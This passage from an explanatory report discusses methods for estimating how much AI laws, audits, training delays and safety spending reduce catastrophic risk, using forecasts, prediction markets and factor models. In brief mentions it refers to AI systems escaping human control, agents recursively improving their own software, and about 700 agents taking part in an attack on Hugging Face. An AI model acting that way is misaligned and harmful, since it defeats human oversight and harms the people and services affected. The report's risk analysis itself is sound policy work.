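Setting *f* at 40% assumes that a poorly enforced law has no effect, which is probably too pessimistic. There is a 20% chance that the law does not survive, and a 40% chance that it survives but the government enforces it poorly. If poor enforcement still achieved a quarter of the intended effect, *f* would be 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 50%. The worked example keeps the simpler figure of 40%.

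### How many models a threshold covers

Even a law in full force reduces risk only from the models it covers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed several compute thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. They divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different inputs to get a range of model counts for each year.

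| Models released by the end of | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The first number in each cell is the median, and the range should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The ranges contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the forecasting model was fitted to data from those years. The database also includes only notable AI models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. On the other hand, some of the AI models will be available only in China or elsewhere outside a US law's reach.

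The medians imply that about 34 new models will pass 10^26 operations in 2028, twice as many as in 2026. The invented law would require an audit of each one. If there were too few qualified auditors, the regulator might accept superficial checks, and the chance of enforcement in substance would fall below 50%.

### Why covering more models may not cover more risk

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, far below the audit law's threshold. The study's uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means the computation needed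 would fall by a factor of between 3 and 28 over those two years. Its data end in 2023, so the current rate may differ.

Whether this undermines the audit law depends on the source of the danger. If the main threat is a fixed skill, such as helping someone make a known pathogen, cheaper models will eventually have it and the law will not cover them. A fixed threshold will still cover the threat if it comes from a new ability that only the largest models have. An analyst who worries mostly about AI systems escaping human control might therefore attribute a larger share of the risk to covered models than one who worries mostly about terrorism.

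Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which takes much less computation than developing the same abilities from scratch. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amendments removed that clause. The amended act does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 total, as SB 53 does, so further training can push a model over the threshold.

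A training threshold also doesn't count the computation used to run a model after training, so the total is the same whether a developer runs one copy or a thousand. A model may solve harder problems if it can reason for longer or if many copies work together. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local.

### Other triggers

An indexed threshold rises with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a steady number that would make an audit office easier to plan. But the rule would stop covering new models trained with a given amount of computation once the largest run was more than ten times bigger, even if such models were still dangerous. An indexed law could also fail the audit law's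 resolution criteria, which do not allow a threshold above 10^26. Once the largest run passed 10^27, a threshold set at a tenth of it would be too high.

Cheaper chips reduce the coverage of a rule with a spending trigger, such as SB 1047's $100 million in training costs. In one estimate that Kumar and Manning use, chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If prices fell to match, $100 million would buy 2.7 times as much computation after two years. The advantage of a spending trigger is that small companies and universities stay exempt however cheap computation becomes.

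A capability trigger would cover any model that showed dangerous skills in testing, whatever its size, and is the only one of these triggers that could reliably cover a small distilled model. However, a developer might not know until after training whether the law applied, and a model with dangerous skills might score low because the testers failed to draw them out. Regulators could combine this trigger with a compute threshold by testing every model above a low threshold and requiring full audits only of those with dangerous skills.

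| Trigger | Likely change in coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | More models each year | Misses capable models that took less training |
| Indexed compute | About 15 new models a year | Drops levels of computation that may still be dangerous |
| Spending | Needs a larger training run each year | Misses cheap models, and costs are hard to verify |
| Capability | Depends on which models have dangerous skills | Relies on good tests, often after training |

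A poor trigger can be partly corrected after a law passes if someone has the power to change it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions, while New York gives its regulator direct power to make rules. Under amendments proposed in a California State Assembly committee, a regulator could have updated SB 1047's definition of a covered model starting in 2027. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that only a new law could have changed the $100 million minimum. A regulator who can update a threshold can reduce coverage as well as increase it, so a forecaster should consider who is likely to hold that power.

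### The covered half

In the worked example, models covered by the audit law account for half of the catastrophic risk. The other half comes from smaller models, models that developers never offer to the US public, and accidents before release. The covered models' share is also illustrative, and it is an average over the risk forecast period. It might start higher and fall as training becomes more efficient.

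The 40% is the chance that the law is in force as written. If it is, the law can address half of the risk.

A forecaster should multiply by the covered models' share of the risk, here one-half, only when estimating the rule's effect from its parts. If the risk is 2% without the rule, and covered models account for 1 percentage point of it, audits that prevented half of that point would lower the total risk to 1.5%. An expert who knows which models the law covers, and who estimates that it would lower the total risk from 2% to 1.5%, has already allowed for the uncovered models. Multiplying the expert's half-point reduction by one-half again would give a quarter of a point, half the correct figure.

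## Asking forecasters for the risk with and without the rule

In direct elicitation, an analyst asks forecasters for the probability of a stated harm with the rule in place and without it, then subtracts. For example, an expert who says that a law would lower the total risk from 2% to 1.5% estimates a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. This is much quicker than calculating the effect from its parts, and the answers can include side effects that nobody has modeled. But each forecaster has to imagine two futures, at least one of which will never happen.

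The questions need as much detail as a betting contract. Abaluck lists five things to settle: the event the forecast depends on, the harm and its size, the deadline, the places covered, and the part AI must play in causing the harm. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without extra biological safeguards. The harm is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people anywhere in the world by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial contributing cause. Forecasters would also answer the same question for a release with the safeguards, and the difference between the two probabilities would be their estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

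### A two-day workshop in 2023

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tried this method in 2023. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that about 20 experienced forecasters and specialists in AI and policy took part. The organizers described four possible worlds in 2030, and the specialists named developments that could lead to each. Teams then forecast how likely a policy was after a given development, or how likely a dangerous development was with and without a given policy. On average, five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are medians.

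One set of questions was about AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. Participants gave a 90% chance that these agents would begin to recursively improve their own software if no rule stopped models from calling themselves through an API, the interface that programs use to reach a model. The estimate was 67% with API restrictions, and 60% if open-sourcing powerful models was also banned.

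The 23-percentage-point gap between 90% and 67% doesn't measure an effect on catastrophic risk, because self-improving agents might do no great harm. The workshop's median forecast was a 2% chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2030, but Aldred doesn't report that forecast separately with and without a policy. An analyst would still have to estimate how much more likely a catastrophe becomes once agents can improve themselves.

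Participants also expected limits on the computation that developers may use to have a side effect. They thought the limits would raise the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead. More rivals could mean a more reckless race, but the group that studied this still expected the limits to do more good than harm.

Several of the policy forecasts have passed their deadlines. The outcomes below are based on the short published descriptions, so detailed resolution criteria could change some of them.

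| Policy | Chance given in 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Probably Yes |
| US limits on training computation by 2025 | 10%, or 30% after an AI disaster | No |
| US president takes a public stance against AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | Probably No |
| Chinese president takes a public stance against AI racing by 2025 | 5% | Probably No |
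| US limits on training computation by 2027 | 15% | None so far |
| API restrictions by 2027 | 7% | None so far |
| Chip firmware that tracks use, by 2028 | 7% | Open |
| US–China treaty on transparency about training runs, by 2030 | 16% | Open |

The reporting forecast probably resolved to Yes because President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department. The White House said in January 2024 that the department was compelling them to do so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a question that required the rule to last would have resolved to No. If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, the two forecasts with that deadline have less than a month left.

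### Epidemic risk with and without safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked a question much closer to the one needed to estimate a rule's effect. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%.

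When the researchers then asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they asked the experts to keep that assumption and add two protections, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Under the first, developers would keep their most capable models closed and guard them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

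The protections therefore lowered the forecast risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds, and removed almost 90% of the increase that the experts attributed to AI. This is a good comparison because both forecasts assume the same dangerous capability, so the lower one can't be the result of experts imagining weaker AI.

The 0.85 points are the combined effect of precautions by AI developers and a legal duty on DNA companies in several major economies, not the effect of a particular bill. They also apply only if AI gives half of non-experts this ability. If an analyst gives that a 20% chance of happening by 2028, the protections reduce the risk by 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 points through this scenario, plus any reduction through the others.

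One of the study's other conditions soon came true, which allows a rare check on a conditional forecast. The median expert had put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a later panel of 77 forecasters put the risk of a 2028 outbreak at only 0.3%. The panel used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion, which should have made its figure higher.

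The panels contained different people, and that may explain the whole difference. Another likely reason is that the experts in the earlier study took a high test score as a sign that AI was also more dangerous in many other ways. The score was less alarming when it came without most of those other changes. Similarly, a forecaster who hears "suppose that the law passes" may imagine the kind of world in which Congress would pass it.

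The later panel also saw the results of a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with access to language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet. After learning this, the panel lowered its median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. A single new result can change a risk forecast by more than many rules would, so an analyst should ask the same people for the risk with and without a rule at the same time.

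### Comparing futures instead of policies

The LEAP survey of mid-2026 asked about a far larger harm, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert's forecasts, which Forecasting Research Institute published, depended on how fast AI progresses:

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
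| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey compared two futures without specifying a policy in either, so the gap between 2% and 10% does not measure the benefit of regulation. If the speed of progress caused the whole gap, a law that lowered the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 45% would reduce the risk by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percentage points. The hypothetical audit law might not slow progress at all. Its main benefit could be making rapid progress safer, which the survey did not measure.

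Some of the forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective laws before a catastrophe could become that large. Their answers already allow for future rules, so the 10% is not the risk without regulation either. Suppose a forecaster gives an overall risk of 10%, and believes that strong regulation has a 50% chance of passing and would halve the risk. If regulation is equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds, that forecaster's risk without it is 13.3%. Halving that would reduce the risk by 6.7 percentage points. Using 10% instead would give a reduction of 5 points, which is a quarter too low.

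*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, first assuming that organizations and governments added no new precautions, then assuming "pragmatic mitigations". The survey left these mitigations vague. MIT Sloan describes them as reasonable, cost-effective interventions. In the experts' ratings, the mitigations reduced the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to five.

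That result suggests the experts think precautions help, but it doesn't show how much a law would reduce the risk. A risk that fell from 11% to 9% and one that fell from 20% to 6% would both have dropped off the list. A financial loss of more than $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, so these probabilities are not comparable with LEAP's.

### Why the risk given passage misleads

Asking forecasters for the risk if a law passes and the risk if it doesn't can give the wrong estimate of the law's effect, even if both answers are accurate. The events that lead Congress to pass the law may also change the risk, and the resulting error can be large.

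Suppose there is a 30% chance of a warning shot. The rule has an 11% chance of passing overall, like the audit law, but is much more likely to pass after a warning shot. If it passes, it is always in force, and it lowers the risk by a twentieth whether or not there is a warning shot.

| | Warning shot | No warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the rule passes | 25% | 5% |
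| Risk of catastrophe without the rule | 8% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the rule | 7.6% | 0.95% |

Out of 1,000 such worlds, the rule passes in 110, of which 75 have a warning shot and 35 do not. A catastrophe happens in about six of these 110 worlds (5.5%). The rule fails in the other 890, of which 225 have a warning shot and 665 do not. A catastrophe happens in about 25 of these 890 worlds (2.8%).

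The rule lowers the average risk from 3.1% to 2.9%, a reduction of about 0.16 percentage points. But someone who subtracts the risk if the rule fails from the risk if it passes will conclude that the rule raises the risk by 2.7 percentage points. This error occurs because warning-shot worlds make up 68% of the worlds in which the rule passes but only 25% of those in which it fails. Even a rule that halved the risk would look slightly harmful in this comparison, with a risk of 2.9% if it passes and 2.8% if it fails.

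Statisticians write P(catastrophe | rule) for the risk in worlds where the rule happens to pass, and P(catastrophe | do(rule)) for the risk if someone put the rule in place without changing anything that came before it. The effect of the rule is the difference between P(catastrophe | do(rule)) and P(catastrophe | do(no rule)).

The workshop's forecasts suggest that the problem is real. Participants gave US limits on computation a 10% chance by 2025, but 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 30%, learning that the limits had passed would raise it to 56%. Putting 30% and 10% into the table above as the chances of passage gives a risk of 4.7% if the rule passes and 2.75% if it doesn't, so a useful rule would still look harmful.

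The bias can also make a rule look more effective than it is. Congress might be more likely to pass an audit law if companies were already cautious and the government was competent, and both would lower the risk even without the law.

The workshop's API forecasts may contain a bias of this kind. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and API restrictions together with a ban on open-sourcing powerful models a 5% chance, so the ban would accompany the restrictions in five of every seven cases. If recursive self-improvement has a 67% chance given API restrictions and a 60% chance given both policies, its chance with API restrictions alone must be about 85%. Most of the apparent drop from 90% to 67% would then come from cases where the ban passed too. These are medians from a handful of people, so they need not fit together exactly, but an advocate for API restrictions alone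 should not claim the whole 23-point drop.

### Asking a better question

One remedy is to tell forecasters to suppose that the law takes effect for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a drafting error that nobody can reverse, and that the world is otherwise the same. In the worked case, a forecaster who follows this instruction gives the correct risks, 3.1% without the rule and 2.9% with it.

This instruction is hard to follow because a law passed by accident would have few supporters, and officials might barely enforce it. The instruction should therefore add that the government enforces the rule as it would any law that Congress had chosen. The answer is also an average over all worlds, including many in which the rule would never pass. In the worked case, the rule lowers the risk by 29 basis points in the worlds where Congress passes it, nearly twice the overall average of 16, because those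 worlds are more dangerous.

Asking about a close vote avoids both difficulties. Forecasters can compare a world in which the bill passes the Senate by one vote with one in which it fails by one vote because a supporter's flight was late. The two worlds start with nearly the same politics and level of danger, the law has real backing, and the answer applies to worlds in which Congress might plausibly act.

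Forecasters can also estimate the risk with and without the rule given the same prior events, first assuming a warning shot has happened and then assuming it hasn't. In the worked case, the rule lowers the risk from 8% to 7.6% after a warning shot, and from 1% to 0.95% without one. Weighting these two reductions by the chances of a warning shot (30%) and of none (70%) gives the rule's true effect. The biorisk study used this approach when it held AI's capability fixed.

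The method fails if the question describes the prior events too loosely, such as by not specifying how severe they were. Suppose half of the warning shots are severe, with a 12% risk afterward and a 40% chance of passage. The other half are mild, with a 4% risk and a 10% chance of passage. The average risk is still 8%, and the average chance of passage is still 25%. But a forecaster told only that "a warning shot happened" would correctly give a risk of 9.9% if the rule passes and 7.2% if it doesn't, because the rule is more likely to pass after a severe warning shot.

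More detail also requires more forecasts. Four yes-or-no events make 16 combinations, and each needs one forecast with the rule and one without it. The events must also come before the decision on the rule, since the rule could affect later ones. For example, if forecasters assume the same number of AI accidents in 2032 with and without audits, they leave out one of the main ways audits could help.

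Waiting until just before the decision greatly reduces this problem, because forecasters then know whether a warning shot has happened and how bad it was, and would learn less about the state of the world from the rule passing. The remaining uncertainty about the vote matters only if it is related to the risk. Ten days before the deadline for SB 1047, forecasters still gave the bill a 23% chance of becoming law, but most of their doubt was about Governor Newsom's political calculations. They would have learned little from his choice about how dangerous AI was, so the difference between the risk given a signature and the risk given a veto could have been a reasonable estimate of the bill's effect. By then, however, a donor considering whether to support the campaign would already have had to spend the money.

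### The dispute over conditional markets

Prediction markets can produce a pair of conditional forecasts backed by traders' money. In one market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a catastrophe happens, but the exchange cancels every trade and refunds the money unless the law passes. A second market cancels its trades unless the law fails. The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed using such prices to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy.

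The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that even perfectly accurate prices would not show what a policy causes. One example is a market on nuclear war that depends on whether President Trump sends the military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would account for the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but they would also reason that a president who ordered one was in a belligerent mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would include both risks.

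Hanson responds in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* that traders use what they know about causes, which a simple statistical analysis does not. If they know everything the decision-maker knows, they learn nothing new from the decision. Hanson accepts that prices can be misleading when the decision-maker has extra information. The remedies are to announce the time of the decision clearly and to let the decision-maker's associates trade.

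Dynomight asked Hanson for the exact assumptions under which prices would converge to the causal probability. Hanson answered that the traders and the decision-maker should use the same kind of probability, but didn't say which kind. His reply doesn't refute Dynomight's central claim as a general statement, but it does describe conditions that would make the problem small.

They came closer to agreement over an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After trading closes, someone flips the coin with the higher-priced contract, and the exchange refunds all trades on the other.

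Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B if traders might learn before the market closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. Someone who pays 90 cents for a coin B contract gains 10 cents if the coin turns out to be always heads. If it turns out to be always tails, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead, and the trader gets the 90 cents back.

Bolton Bailey ran a real market on such a pair of coins, in which the nature of coin B was announced 24 hours before the close. Until the announcement, traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that these prices were badly biased, which he attributes to traders setting them before the arrival of information that the decision would depend on. The prices were sound by the close, when that information was public. If nobody knows when the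 decision will come, Hanson would open a new market just before each possible date and include "wait" as one of the options.

Promising to follow the market does not by itself remove the bias. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an essay from 2015, had proposed a binding commitment to base the decision on the prices. But the decision in the coin market was based on the prices, and the early bids were still wrong. Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can fix a market that cancels trades whenever the price is too low. Traders neither gain nor lose in the cancelled cases, so two people who disagree only about those cases will pay the same price, and the price can't show which of them is right.

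A commenter on Dynomight's essay defended a weaker claim, that such markets may still rank the best option first even if the other prices are wrong. The commenter reasoned that traders can safely overpay for a bad option only while it is unlikely to win. A trader whose bid might cause the coin to be flipped has to consider how it will land. A correct ranking might be enough to choose between two policies, but estimating expected risk reduction also requires knowing the size of the effect.

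For a federal AI law, Dynomight's objection is the stronger one in practice. If a market on whether the audit law would pass by the end of 2028 opened in December 2026, two years of news would come between its early prices and the decision, which is the sequence Hanson warns against. Congress would not promise to follow the market, and legislators who know how a vote will go may be barred from trading on it. A market that ran for the last hour before a final vote would come much closer to meeting Hanson's conditions.

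### Random decisions

If a lottery decided whether a rule took effect, forecasters would learn nothing about the world from its passage. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast can give people a reason to misreport, but that they do best by reporting honestly if every option has some chance of being chosen and the payouts are adjusted for that chance. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies this to checking scientific studies. If each study has a 5% chance of being selected for a replication attempt, the exchange pays 20 times the normal amount on the selected studies, so traders have the same incentive to be accurate about every study.

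No legislature would adopt laws by lottery, so in *Decision Selection Bias* Hanson proposes randomly rejecting only about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. A commenter asked whether the market would then have to be conditional on the decision having been random.

The worked case suggests that it would. If a lottery blocked one in 20 of the rules that Congress passed, the risk across all worlds without the rule would rise only from 2.77% to 2.79%, because in nearly all of those worlds Congress would not have passed the rule. Comparing that figure with the 5.5% risk in worlds where the rule survived would be as misleading as before. A market that paid out only when the lottery blocked a rule would show a risk of 5.8%. Comparing that with 5.5% would give the correct effect, a reduction of 29 basis points in worlds where Congress acts.

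Even then, market prices would have to be accurate to a fraction of a cent. An effect of 29 basis points changes the price of a $1 contract by about 0.3 cents, which is less than the distortion from tying up money for a year. Traders may also have to wait decades for the contract to settle, and those who bet on a catastrophe may not survive to collect. Contracts could instead cover smaller events that an audit law should affect, such as the theft of a model or a costly AI-enabled cyberattack. These events are more likely and the contracts would settle sooner, but an analyst would then have to estimate how the events relate to catastrophe.

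### The DEATH BETS Act

US exchanges may soon be unable to list some of these contracts. On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote. The bill would stop federally regulated markets from listing contracts that expressly refer to terrorism, assassination, war or US military operations, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, could add similar activities by rule. According to Grigera Naón's *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (2026), the bill would also bar any contract likely to resolve mainly on an individual's death, even if its wording doesn't mention death.

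A contract on whether terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon would clearly be illegal. It is less clear whether the phrase "death of an individual" would cover a contract on an event that kills a million people. The bill's sponsor, Adam Schiff, objected on the Senate floor to rewarding bets on a mass casualty event, so the commission might well treat such contracts as similar to the banned ones. A contract on $100 billion in damage from an AI failure would probably remain legal if its wording avoided war and terrorism. The bill would not affect contracts on whether Congress will pass an AI law.

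The House had not voted on the bill by late November, and it will expire in early January 2027 if the House doesn't pass it before then. Surveys such as LEAP could continue even if the bill became law, because its ban applies only to contracts on regulated exchanges.

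## Calculating the effect on risk from its parts

An analyst can split a rule's effect on risk into factors, estimate each one and multiply them, instead of asking forecasters for the risk with and without the rule. People who disagree about the answer can then see which factor they disagree about, and sometimes check it. But errors multiply too. If four factors are each twice as high as they should be, the product is 16 times too high. Leaving out a factor has the same result as setting it to 100%.

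### An estimate for one seat in Congress

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress. Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher, argued the same day that donating to the campaign was an unusually good way to reduce existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Neyman estimated that electing Bores would lower that risk by about 1 in 5,000.

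| Factor | Value | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in existential risk between generally wise and generally unwise US decisions on AI | 5 percentage points | Neyman's own probabilities |
| Congress's share of the government's importance | 10% | A judgment that the executive branch matters more |
| Improvement in Congress with Bores as a member | 2% | His possible influence on spending bills and AI laws |
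| Routes outside that seat | × 2 | His chance of reaching higher office |

The product is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or two basis points. None of the factors comes from data. Neyman told readers that the answer was sensitive to his views and invited them to substitute their own numbers.

The 5-point difference limits the final estimate. Someone who thinks the risk would be only 2% even under an unwise government can't accept a difference of more than 2 points, so their answer can be at most 1 in 12,500. The government may also not cause all of the difference, since a country that governs AI wisely may have more careful companies too. The 10% is an average over all decisions about AI, so it may be too low for someone who thinks the most important step is a binding law, which only Congress can pass.

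If all 535 members of Congress mattered equally, replacing one completely unwise member with a completely wise one would improve Congress by 0.19%. Neyman's figure of 2% is almost 11 times that, because he thought Bores might be the only member to make AI safety a priority and know the subject well. Such a member might, for example, get $1 billion for AI safety into a spending bill worth trillions.

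A similar test works for the doubling for other routes, which implies that half of the benefit, or 1 in 10,000, comes from offices Bores might hold later. Neyman gave him a 4% chance of a cabinet-level post if he won the House seat. If that post accounted for the whole half, Bores would have to lower existential risk by 1 in 400 while in it, a twentieth of the gap between wise and unwise government. That is a lot for one official, though Neyman also counted a 4% chance of the Senate and smaller chances of other offices, which would account for some of the benefit.

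Halving any factor halves the answer, so the least certain factors matter most. The improvement in Congress could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, which puts the answer anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000. The doubling matters least, because removing it only halves the answer.

The Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 could test only Neyman's forecast of the race, which put Bores's chance of winning at 20% in October 2025 and 30% the following April. The 1 in 5,000 figure is an estimate of the effect of Bores holding the seat, so the primary result would not make it more or less credible.

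### Using delay as an intermediate step

Some analysts estimate how much time a policy would buy, then how much safer the extra time would make the world. For example, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions. The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

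The group uses a mathematical model of AI development in which capability depends on the total computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Software improves through research, which needs computation for experiments and labor from people and AI systems. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, but better AI speeds up the research. To estimate how long a policy would delay a given capability, forecasters calculate when the capability would arrive with and without the policy, then take the difference. They do this for many plausible sets of inputs and use the median delay.

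Anthropic recovers most of the six weeks because it postponed a training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the run will start with better methods in January. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. One possible reason is that multiplying total computation by current efficiency treats each new method as if it also improved past training runs. In practice, a company has to use more computation to benefit from a new method, and postponing a run delays that benefit.

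Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effect of both waiting periods, assuming the longer one started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

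| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait does more than a single six-week postponement because it applies again to each new model. But even the 60-day wait gains only about four months. Gould and Bostock explain that this is because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

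The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a much closer link between computation and progress. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so two years of such a slowdown would leave AI a year behind where it would have been.

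The paper tested part of this theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. This supports the idea that computation matters, but comparing existing models can't show how fast software would improve once AI did most of the research. An analyst who expects AI to speed up research greatly will predict less delay from a limit on computation.

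### From delay to risk

A delay at one company may not delay the rest of the field. According to Amodei's announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival is three weeks behind the leader, postponing the leader's model by six weeks delays the first dangerous model by three weeks at most.

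The delay also has to last until the extra time is useful. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period may not lengthen that period, and could even shorten it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes one way to lose the time gained. If a government suddenly lifts a limit on training computation, or developers find a way around it, the developers may catch up to where they would have been without the limit.

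Finally, someone has to use the extra time to reduce risk, and the analyst has to estimate how quickly they can do so. Suppose a year's delay across the whole field would cut a 3.1% risk of catastrophe by a tenth, or 0.31 percentage points, with the risk falling at an even rate over the year. A 126-day delay would then cut it by 0.11 points, and a three-day delay by about 0.0025 points, or 1 in 39,000.

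The even rate is a convenient assumption that many people would reject. Amodei has argued that just an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, the first few months of delay might remove very little risk unless they led to a longer slowdown.

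Counting only days of delay also misses some of the benefits of Anthropic's decision. Better security could stop someone from stealing the model even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the original date. An analyst should estimate that benefit separately.

The effect of the invented audit law also depends on when it passes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI progress much. The audit law might not pass until late 2028, which on that timeline could be too late to prevent much of the danger.

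### Effectiveness in Jones's spending model

The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction (*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, 2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person.

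That calculation gives the value of a safer world but not the cost of making it safer. Jones adds the cost through an equation for how risk falls as spending rises. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

**risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^*g***

Here δ₀ is the extinction risk with no spending, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove. The symbol ξ is the share of this removable risk that spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove, and *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before.

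In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending could remove up to half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP and, by the equation above, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The case for such large spending depends on what the money achieves. Jones derives an approximate test for whether to spend anything:

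**ξ × years of spending × value of removing the removable risk > 1**

The last term, a multiple of one year's GDP, is 0.6 in the main case, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and spending is worthwhile. If spending were a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero, even with the same value of life and the same 1% extinction risk.

Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain input to see the spread of results. Across 10 million draws, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of draws and zero in 33%.

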